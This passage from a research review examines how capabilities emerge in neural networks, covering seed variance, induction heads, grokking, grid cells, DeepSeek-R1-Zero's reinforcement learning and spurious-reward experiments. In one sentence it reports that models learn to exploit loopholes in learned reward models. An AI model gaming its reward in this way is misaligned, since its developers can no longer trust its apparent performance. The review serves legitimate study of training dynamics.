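Baherwani and colleagues could make the skill appear earlier by copying attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one. They copied the patterns of up to 16 attention heads. Copying one was not enough, because to continue the repeated list a model needed both a head that attended to the previous token and one that located the matching place in the first copy of the list. Other components must already have been working, because the researchers changed only the attention patterns. But consecutive checkpoints were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the experiment shows what a model still lacked just before the skill appeared and does little to explain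 why some seeds took so much longer than others to reach that point.

One possible reason larger models are more reliable is that each attention head has a separate chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn it. If every head had an independent 5% chance, a model with 8 heads would learn the pattern 34% of the time, one with 32 heads 81% of the time, and one with 128 heads 99.9% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since a skill may need several heads working together, but they show how an outcome that is unlikely for any one head can be almost certain for the whole model.

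The perfect success rate at the two largest sizes was measured with a single prompt. The researchers found that a model may learn to solve different prompts for the same skill at different times. When they compared several prompts at the largest size, they kept only the models that solved all of them, which left seven of the ten.

Ten runs, even if all succeed, are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four at the usual 95% confidence level. Eighty successes out of 80, as in some of the Qwen experiments, would rule out failure rates above about 4%.

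### What stays the same across runs

Other results look much more orderly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs at the same five Pythia sizes, with ten seeds at each size. Both the starting weights and the order of the data differed between seeds. Models of the same size usually had similar average accuracy on standard tests, and their training passed through similar phases. Around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, the models began to answer better than chance.

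The models agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If the models use four answer options equally often, they disagree on about 37.5% of questions at that level, compared with 75% by chance, even if their average scores are the same.

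Averaging over many questions cancels out much of the variation between seeds, which helps to reconcile the study with the results on individual prompts. Some of the stability also comes from models of every size doing no better than chance on several of the harder tests.

Only two of the 50 runs were clearly abnormal, and both were among the ten largest models. Their loss suddenly spiked and their accuracy dropped. Statistics calculated from their weights began to look unusual long before accuracy fell, but the researchers needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably. Larger models may be more likely to acquire a given skill, but their training as a whole can also be more prone to fail.

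Models also learn skills in a fairly regular order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. It counted a task as learned when the model first reached 80% accuracy. Copying and working out whom a pronoun refers to came early, followed by capitalizing letters, forming plurals, and then translating. Multi-step arithmetic came later.

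Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation between the two models' orders averaged 0.81 and was never lower than 0.64, even for models trained on quite different data. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation. The researchers could also predict the learning curves of many combined tasks from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations, without testing the model on the combined tasks during training.

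Part of the order probably reflects how skills build on each other. A combined task, such as translating a word and then capitalising it, usually appeared no earlier than either of its components. This held in 54 of the 76 cases the researchers examined. In 19 cases the combined task appeared before one component, and in three it appeared before both.

The agreement also depends on the definition of "learned". When the researchers instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that this measure is misleading, because a weak model can reach half of its own best score while still being bad at the task. With the fixed threshold, they treated all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, so some of the agreement comes from tasks that were too hard for both models.

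Models can learn skills in a consistent order even when the timing varies with the random seed. Suppose models typically learn copying after 5,000 steps and translation after 50,000, and the seed can halve or double either number. Copying will then appear between steps 2,500 and 10,000, and translation between steps 25,000 and 100,000. The timing of each skill varies fourfold, but copying always comes first. If two skills normally appear at almost the same time, the seed could easily reverse their order.

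The curriculum study compares different models but not different seeds of one model, so we can't tell from it how much of the remaining disagreement comes from chance and how much from differences in size, data or design.

### Large models are rarely trained twice

Training models repeatedly with different random seeds can show that chance determines whether any one small model acquires a capability, that a consistent fraction of models of that size acquire it, and that nearly all larger models do. For the larger models, it is wrong to describe the capability as a "lucky outcome."

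Large models may still have lucky skills, because each skill seems to have its own range of sizes in which the seed matters. Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether a model could work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. At around 124 million weights, models from most seeds often lacked this ability, although all ten models learned to continue the repeated list at 160 million. A much larger model might learn both skills with any seed but still depend on its seed for something harder, such as a long proof.

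Few researchers can compare large models across random seeds. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) has the largest models among the collections of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues list. It trained ten models with 7 billion weights each on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed for their starting weights. The checkpoints are not public, so other researchers cannot check them for skills that the original team did not test.

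Partial retraining takes less compute than a full run, and results from small models can suggest which skills to watch. Neither can establish how often a full run of a much larger model would succeed. Counting successes also doesn't explain why a skill appears as often as it does. A skill might appear in 95% of runs because it helps the model fit the training data, or because the architecture makes it easy to learn as a by-product of something else.

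The same uncertainty affects many of the original examples of emergent abilities. Each point in Wei and colleagues' graphs is one model. GPT-3 failed at Word in Context with 175 billion weights and PaLM succeeded with 540 billion. The skill might require a model larger than GPT-3, or GPT-3 might have had a moderate chance of learning it and an unlucky run. Someone would have to train GPT-3 again several times to distinguish these explanations.

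## Experiments that vary the data, the architecture and the regularisation

Researchers can look for the cause of a skill by keeping the loss formula fixed, changing something else about the training, and checking whether the skill still appears. They have mostly done this with small networks, which need little enough compute that they can be trained many times.

The same loss function can reward different behaviour on different data. For example, a loss that scores how well a network predicts the next label rewards looking back at earlier labels only when they help with the prediction.

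### Data that favour in-context learning

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters to find out why models like GPT-3 can pick up tasks from examples in the prompt. Each input contained eight labelled images and a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels in its weights.

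In some sequences, which the researchers call bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the eight labelled images, so the network could find a matching image and copy its label. In the other sequences the images were random, and with 1,600 characters a match would appear only about 0.5% of the time.

To see which method a network had learned, the researchers tested it on new characters that they labelled 0 or 1 at random. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and guessing is right half the time. As the number of bursty sequences in the training data increased, the networks did better on this test and worse at recalling memorised labels.

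In-context learning required a large number of characters as well as burstiness, and it improved as the number rose from 100 to 1,600. It also improved when each character appeared in 20 people's handwriting instead of as one repeated image. The extra variety made the whole problem harder, but it hindered memorisation more than it hindered looking for a match.

Ordinary text has similar properties. A surname may be absent from most documents but appear ten times in one. Word frequencies also roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. When the characters followed this distribution, the networks memorised the ten most common ones and still learned new ones from context. With a much steeper distribution, in-context learning disappeared. A related theoretical result in *How Does the Pretraining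 Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) is that data with more weight on rare cases help a model identify a new task from its prompt, but make it generalise worse when training data are limited.

The architecture mattered too. Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with recurrent networks of the same depth and number of weights. They tried many training settings, but none of these networks did better than guessing on the new characters.

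In these experiments, in-context learning was an instrumental capability, because it lowered the loss on bursty sequences. If the same is true of language models, the clustering of rare words in text was a hidden requirement. But handwritten characters are very different from text, so the claim about language models needs other evidence.

### Induction heads

Some of that evidence concerns induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes as the main source of in-context learning. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Ms Abernathy" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Ms" again, the head raises the probability of "Abernathy".

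The induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before. The position of "Abernathy" therefore carries the information that "Ms" preceded it. When "Ms" appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies "Abernathy". The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

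Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from under 0.22 bits to about 0.58 bits between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot combine heads from different layers, showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture to give every head direct access to the preceding token, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

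Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the text instead. They generated artificial text from real word-pair statistics, controlling how often a token from earlier in the passage reappeared and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models, induction heads formed only when both rates were high enough. They formed when 10% of tokens were repeats and the same successor followed 30% of the time, but not when 30% were repeats and the same successor followed 10% of the time. The number of repeated pairs is the same in both cases, but copying the earlier successor is correct three times as often in the first.

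With real text, they could predict when induction heads would form before training began. If each update uses B passages of C tokens, the number of updates needed is about

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

The predicted number of updates is about 2,800 for 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, and it falls by 35% if the passages are twice as long. The predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed timing in models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size made no significant difference, and three random seeds gave similar results.

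This result is much more orderly than that of Baherwani and colleagues, who found that the seed strongly affects when a model learns to continue a repeated list of numbers. The results may differ because Aoyama and colleagues measured whether the model attends to the right place in a random sequence. A model can learn to do this before the correct token becomes its most likely answer to a particular prompt.

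### Does copying lead to the rest of in-context learning?

Copying cannot explain every kind of in-context learning. If a prompt reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer "Cairo" appears nowhere in it. Because in-context learning improved just as induction heads formed, many researchers suspected that the ability to copy enabled models to do these other tasks.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by changing the loss, unlike the experiments above, to remove the reward for copying. They trained a model with a billion weights and excluded from the loss every token that a model could have predicted by repeating an earlier pair. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text.

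After 5,000 steps, this model correctly continued repeated random sequences 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%. The drop in copying therefore came from which tokens they left out, not how many.

The model could still do tasks like naming capitals. Over 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers removed prompts whose examples happened to contain the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. On three of the tasks, which involved whole sentences, the ordinary model's score fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, which means much of its earlier score came from copying.

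Copying thus behaves like an instrumental capability, since most of it disappears when training doesn't reward it. The ability to produce answers that aren't in the prompt does not depend on strong copying, at least in this model. That ability may well be instrumental too, because training on the remaining 68.3% of the text could still reward it. The main results come from one seed per condition, with two smaller supplementary runs.

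The experiment also weakens the argument that Olsson and colleagues based on their measure of in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues found that the sudden improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens mostly reflects copying. The ordinary model showed no sudden improvement on tokens that a model could not copy.

### Why in-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using only bursty sequences. At every depth tested, the networks learned to match images in context and then gradually lost the ability, while their training loss kept falling. A low loss on this objective therefore does not imply in-context learning, even though every training sequence rewarded it.

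Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used a smaller version of the experiment in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* to identify what replaced in-context learning. Suppose character X always had the label 24 during training and Y always had 25. The researchers showed a network X labelled 25 and Y labelled 24, then asked for X's label. Early in training the network answered 25, copying the label from the matching image. Later it answered 24, the label it had memorised for X. But it could do this only if 24 appeared somewhere in the prompt, so its final strategy combined memory and context.

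Both strategies use second-layer heads to copy a label, and these heads hardly changed when the network switched strategies. The first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position.

This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only in-context learning could solve, and it made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished learning the mixed strategy. In-context learning can therefore develop faster when another strategy also works on the data, because learning that strategy builds some of the parts in-context learning needs.

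The researchers suspected that in-context learning eventually gives way to memorisation because matching two different drawings of the same character is less reliable than matching a drawing to a memorised label. When they tested this by making the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted in both the small networks and the 12-layer ones.

Neither study tested a full language model. In the 2023 experiments, many rare characters in the data delayed the fading. Natural text has many rare words, which may be why nobody had reported the fading in large language models at the time.

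### Grokking

A capability can also appear long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described small networks that fitted their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, then learned the general rule much later. They called this grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network did it. The task was addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answer for every training pair but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too.

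The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. If we place the numbers 0 to 112 evenly around a circle, adding two of them means rotating by one angle and then by the other, and sums above 112 wrap around automatically. For each possible answer c, the network calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

With k = 1, the neighbouring answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from the correct answer's 1. The network therefore adds up the results for several values of k, which correspond to going round the circle at different speeds. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined mainly used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

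The training examples didn't require this method, because memorising the roughly 3,800 answers fits them just as well and the pairs outside the training set never affected the loss. Nanda and colleagues found that the result depended on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Memorising the answers takes larger weights than using one method for all of them, so weight decay favours the general method.

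"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" divides training into three phases. The network memorises the examples, then gradually builds the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally weight decay removes the memorised answers. The sudden improvement on new pairs comes in the last phase, after the general method is in place. The paper's networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

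*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with only about 12,000 weights to add modulo 10, using ten seeds per setting. With no weight decay, 20% of runs learned the general rule. With weight decay of 0.1, 90% did, and with 1.0, the value Nanda and colleagues had used, none did. So weight decay isn't strictly necessary in these networks, and too much of it prevents learning altogether. Even with only ten seeds per setting, a difference as large as that between 20% and 90% would arise less than 1% of the time if weight decay had no effect.

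Researchers also disagree about what weight decay does. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further by scaling up its outputs, which makes it more confident without changing any answer. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that this scaling delays generalisation and can eventually cause rounding errors that stop learning. On this account, weight decay helps mainly by keeping the weights from growing too large. The experiments show that weight decay matters, but they are consistent with both explanations.

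*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that different training settings produce different circuits for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the particular frequencies a network uses to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some of the random starting weights give certain frequencies an early advantage. Chance may therefore determine which frequencies a network uses, even though its use of angles is not accidental under the right settings.

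A network can also lose the general rule after learning it. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes a report of networks that grokked and then stopped generalising after much more training.

### Inductive bias as an explanation

Explanations that appeal to inductive bias can easily become circular. If our only evidence that a network is biased towards general rules is that it learned one, the bias doesn't explain why it did. To avoid this, we need to measure or change the bias separately from the result, and weight decay is one way to change it.

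*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general account. In one of its tasks, each training sequence consists of coloured balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns. A network can memorise the contents of every urn and work out which one the balls came from, or it can ignore the particular urns and estimate the proportions from the balls it has seen so far. Memorising predicts the training sequences better, but only the general strategy works well on a new urn.

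The networks memorised when there were few urns and used the general strategy when there were many. With intermediate numbers, they started with the general strategy and later switched to memorising, much like the networks that lost in-context learning.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain all three patterns as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Suppose that memorising adds a one-off 1,000 units of complexity but reduces loss by 0.01 units per example. The total reduction in loss will match the added complexity after 100,000 examples, and the network will then switch to memorising. With ten times as many urns, memorising might add 10,000 units of complexity. It would also reduce loss by less per example, because the set of urns would look more like the full range of possible urns. The switch would then come after more than a million examples. Their model is more complicated, but it also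 predicts that the delay grows faster than the number of urns.

With only three adjustable numbers, their model closely predicted the networks' outputs, including in conditions the researchers had not used to set those numbers. That is a good reason to think the explanation isn't circular. But the tasks are simple enough that researchers can write down the best version of each strategy, which nobody can do for a language model.

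Whether a capability like modular addition counts as instrumental depends on what we include in the objective. Once a network has memorised the training pairs, learning a general method for addition does little to reduce the prediction loss. But weight decay acts roughly like an extra loss term that penalises large weights, and the general method lowers that term. So training favoured the general method if we count the penalty as part of the objective, but if we count only prediction, the method came from the network's inductive bias.

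### Number and face units in untrained networks

Researchers can also leave out training entirely. Any capability that remains must come from the architecture and the random starting weights.

Many animals can estimate how many objects they see without counting, and some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) looked for similar units in AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They shuffled the weights within each layer to destroy what the network had learned, showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots, and still found units that responded most strongly to particular numbers.

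Shuffling keeps the original set of weight values, so it might preserve some trace of training. The same group avoided this problem in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021), which found number-selective units in networks with random starting weights. They proposed that these units combine simpler ones, some that respond more as the number of dots grows and some that respond less. For example, one unit might respond to 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 dots with strengths of 0, 6, 9, 10 and 10, and another with strengths of 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0. A unit that adds their responses gets 10, 15, 16, 14 and 10, so it responds most to 10 dots.

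Random connections will produce many such combinations without an objective that favours them, which makes number selectivity one of the clearest examples of a by-product of architecture. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for faces. It also reports units that preferred various other objects, which suggests that the architecture produces many kinds of selectivity and has no special tendency towards faces.

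Some of these units could be false positives. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 43,264 units, so a test with a false-positive rate of 1% would pick out more than 400 even if none were selective. Jang and colleagues used three sets of dot patterns, which helps exclude units that respond to something else, such as the total area of the dots.

Selective units alone also don't give a network a capability. To show that an untrained network could compare numbers or detect faces, the researchers had to train a simple classifier to use the information in the units' responses.

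Some number selectivity appears in random, untrained networks and so needs no learning, but training may still sharpen it or add to it. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, studied a network trained to recognise objects and found units that responded most to an empty display. Removing these units impaired the network's judgements of zero. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* argues that number sense comes from architecture together with learning to model images, without labels or rewards.

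### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the brains of rats and other mammals. Each one fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the space the animal is exploring. Neuroscientists think grid cells help animals track their position from their own movements. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported that networks trained to track position developed similar units. Other groups soon reported the same, and it seemed that the task alone might explain why brains have grid cells.

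Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained thousands of networks with different architectures, settings and training targets. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid cells.

Whether grid cells appeared depended heavily on the training target. Researchers had often trained networks to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which fires around a single location, instead of asking for the position as coordinates. Grid cells appeared mainly when each simulated place cell also had a ring of reduced activity around its preferred location and the researchers had chosen a suitable width for the ring. Networks trained to output coordinates or simple bumps of activity could learn the task without grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had in effect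 built the result into their choices.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had produced some of the earlier results, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their published theory already explained which networks should develop grid cells. The theory predicts a triangular lattice when the targets have the right spatial structure and the units' activity cannot be negative. They argued that many of the failures came from settings where it predicts no grid cells, and so did not count against it.

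Both sides agree that training a network to track position is not sufficient to produce grid cells, and that the form of the target matters. They disagree about whether the necessary targets are a reasonable assumption about the brain or a choice that researchers made because it gave the desired result, and training more networks cannot settle that. The experiment is fairly decisive for classifying the capability. Many networks track position well without grid cells, so good performance at the task does not imply that a network has them. In the networks that did develop them, the shape of the targets was a hidden requirement.

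Later work has produced grid cells in other ways. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) adds a constraint on the network's internal activity, and Schaeffer and Fiete's own group obtained grid cells in 2023 with a different, self-supervised objective. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) derives them from a small set of constraints. If several sets of assumptions lead to grid cells, we can infer little about which set was responsible from finding the cells in a brain or a network.

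Grid cells may not be responsible for tracking position even when they are present. Vemund Schøyen and colleagues reported in 2023 that another type of cell did this in their simulated agents. If so, the grid cells in those agents would be closer to a by-product.

### What interventions add to observation

Olsson and colleagues note that watching two things change together is less convincing than changing one and measuring the effect on the other. Induction heads and in-context learning, which they studied, appeared together in dozens of models, and more observations of the same kind would only have strengthened the impression that all in-context learning depended on copying. Şahin and colleagues had to suppress copying to find that in-context learning need not always depend on it.

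An intervention needs controls because it usually changes more than the researchers intend. Without the model trained with random tokens left out, the researchers could not have ruled out that copying was lost because of training on less text. Changing the number of characters also changes how often each one appears in training, so Chan and colleagues compared networks after the same number of exposures.

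Interventions can also show that a capability depends on the data and the architecture jointly. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned from context when the data were bursty but not when they weren't, and recurrent networks didn't learn from context even with bursty data. Changing either the data or the architecture removed the whole capability, so the common question of how much each contributed has no answer.

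## Experiments that vary the reward or the fine-tuning task

Researchers can also change which behaviours they reward during training and see which others change as a result. With large models they usually do this after pretraining, because repeating pretraining would take far more compute. These experiments start with a network that already has many capabilities, so it is often hard to tell whether a new reward created a capability or only made the model use an existing one more often.

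### Longer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning on worked solutions. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek calculated it with simple rules because it had found that models learn to exploit loopholes in learned reward models.

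The training algorithm, GRPO, compares responses to the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question. If four were correct, training made the tokens in those four more probable and the tokens in the other twelve less probable. If all 16 were correct or all 16 were wrong, their correctness provided no training signal.

Over 10,400 updates, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. DeepSeek counted uses of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000.

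Self-checking looks like an instrumental capability here, since it can turn a wrong answer into a right one. But the word counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the list includes "but" and "however", which are likely to appear more often in any longer text. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the late surge in "wait" may be partly due to the new limit.

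### What the base model already did

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and several other base models. Before any reinforcement learning, nearly all the models produced some reflective passages, and DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote both "wait" and "aha". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate than its other responses. That comparison may understate the value of reflection, because a model might reflect more on harder questions.

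Liu and colleagues also found that some of the extra length in responses is a by-product of the training algorithm, GRPO, rather than a sign of better reasoning. GRPO divides each response's effect on training by its length. A wrong answer of 100 tokens is therefore penalised ten times as much per token as a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. When the researchers removed this division and a second adjustment, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and reasoning performance held up.

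*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the base model's pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. If the base model learned to check its work from such text, self-checking in R1-Zero is a co-opted capability that reinforcement learning trained the model to use more often.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the word "wait" back through a base model's earlier training, cites several studies that found reflection or self-correction before reinforcement learning. It also cites a report of self-verification emerging during reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion weights, but notes that the report does not give the base model's rate of self-verification. Without that rate, we can't tell how much reinforcement learning added.

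*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied this kind of training to many base models and found distinct patterns in different models. Training failed when the problems were too hard for the base model to explore, as we would expect if the model never produced a correct answer to reward.

### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

The dispute over whether such training adds abilities turns on a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem at k if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

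1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With ten samples, two of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 3% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

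*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, on two sets of maths problems not used in training.

| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
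| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model find existing solutions more often without giving it new ones.

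Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, since a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level math questions. The base model answered 25 of these problems correctly at least once, and for 24 of those 25, at least one solution was sound. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

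The evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is less consistent than the evidence that training fails to widen it. The changes on MATH-500 involve only a few problems. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the Omni-MATH test problems, three ended very slightly above the base model at pass@256. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its pass@k score at every k, so the metric can detect a wider range.

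Part of the disagreement is about the word "ability". If an ability is something a system can do reliably, then a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts lacks it, and training that raises the rate to 90% has created it. Yue and colleagues use a looser standard, under which a model has the ability if it can solve the problem at least once in a realistic number of attempts. They acknowledge that with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution.

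Steady improvement on each step of a problem can also look like a new ability, as it can with exact-match scores on long answers. If a base model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, its pass@256 will be close to zero. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the problem in 36% of attempts.

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could take a model beyond the capabilities of its base model. Their longest run in the table had 450 steps, compared with more than 10,000 for R1-Zero. Sampling 32 responses per question instead of eight raised pass@k slightly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model when it follows a curriculum.

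### Random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model can already do, a good reward might not always be necessary. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training copies of one model with five different rewards. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics and which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

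| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone (a 50% probability for any response) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only when the reward depended on the correct answer.

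The researchers traced much of the gain to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code, although it could not run the code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, against 28% for the others. (One of the paper's tables gives 35%, but only 28% is consistent with the overall score.) Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. On average across the rewards, questions on which the model switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58% of the improvement.

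They also manipulated code reasoning directly. Forcing each response to begin with a sentence about using Python raised the score by 15 points with no training, but lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared when they rewarded only responses that contained no Python. On MATH-500, the gain from rewarding wrong answers remained after the same change, so code reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

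GRPO compares each response with the group average, so random rewards encourage and discourage a given habit equally often. Random rewards can still strengthen a habit, and Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.9 would reach the lower limit at 0.72 but could never reach the upper limit of 1.08. Clipping can therefore block some downward pushes on very common tokens but no upward ones, so habits that were already strong tend to get stronger.

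When the researchers removed clipping, in three different ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the seed. Clipping made the improvement a systematic effect of the algorithm on this model rather than a matter of luck. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

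### Were the test questions in the training data?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that Qwen2.5 had seen the benchmark problems during pretraining, and the evidence for it is strong. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

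Shao and colleagues' own results partly support this. On the 2024 AIME, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewards that did not use the correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards shifts the model towards retrieving stored answers.

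But memorised answers can't explain everything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when the numbers in familiar questions were changed, which suggests it had also learned methods. The two explanations are also compatible, since clipping could explain why random rewards strengthen an existing habit, and leaked test questions could explain why that habit leads to such high scores on an old benchmark.

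*Checking the Checkers* also reviews a third view, that clipping is too weak to carry a useful signal and that the outcome depends on how strong the model is. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

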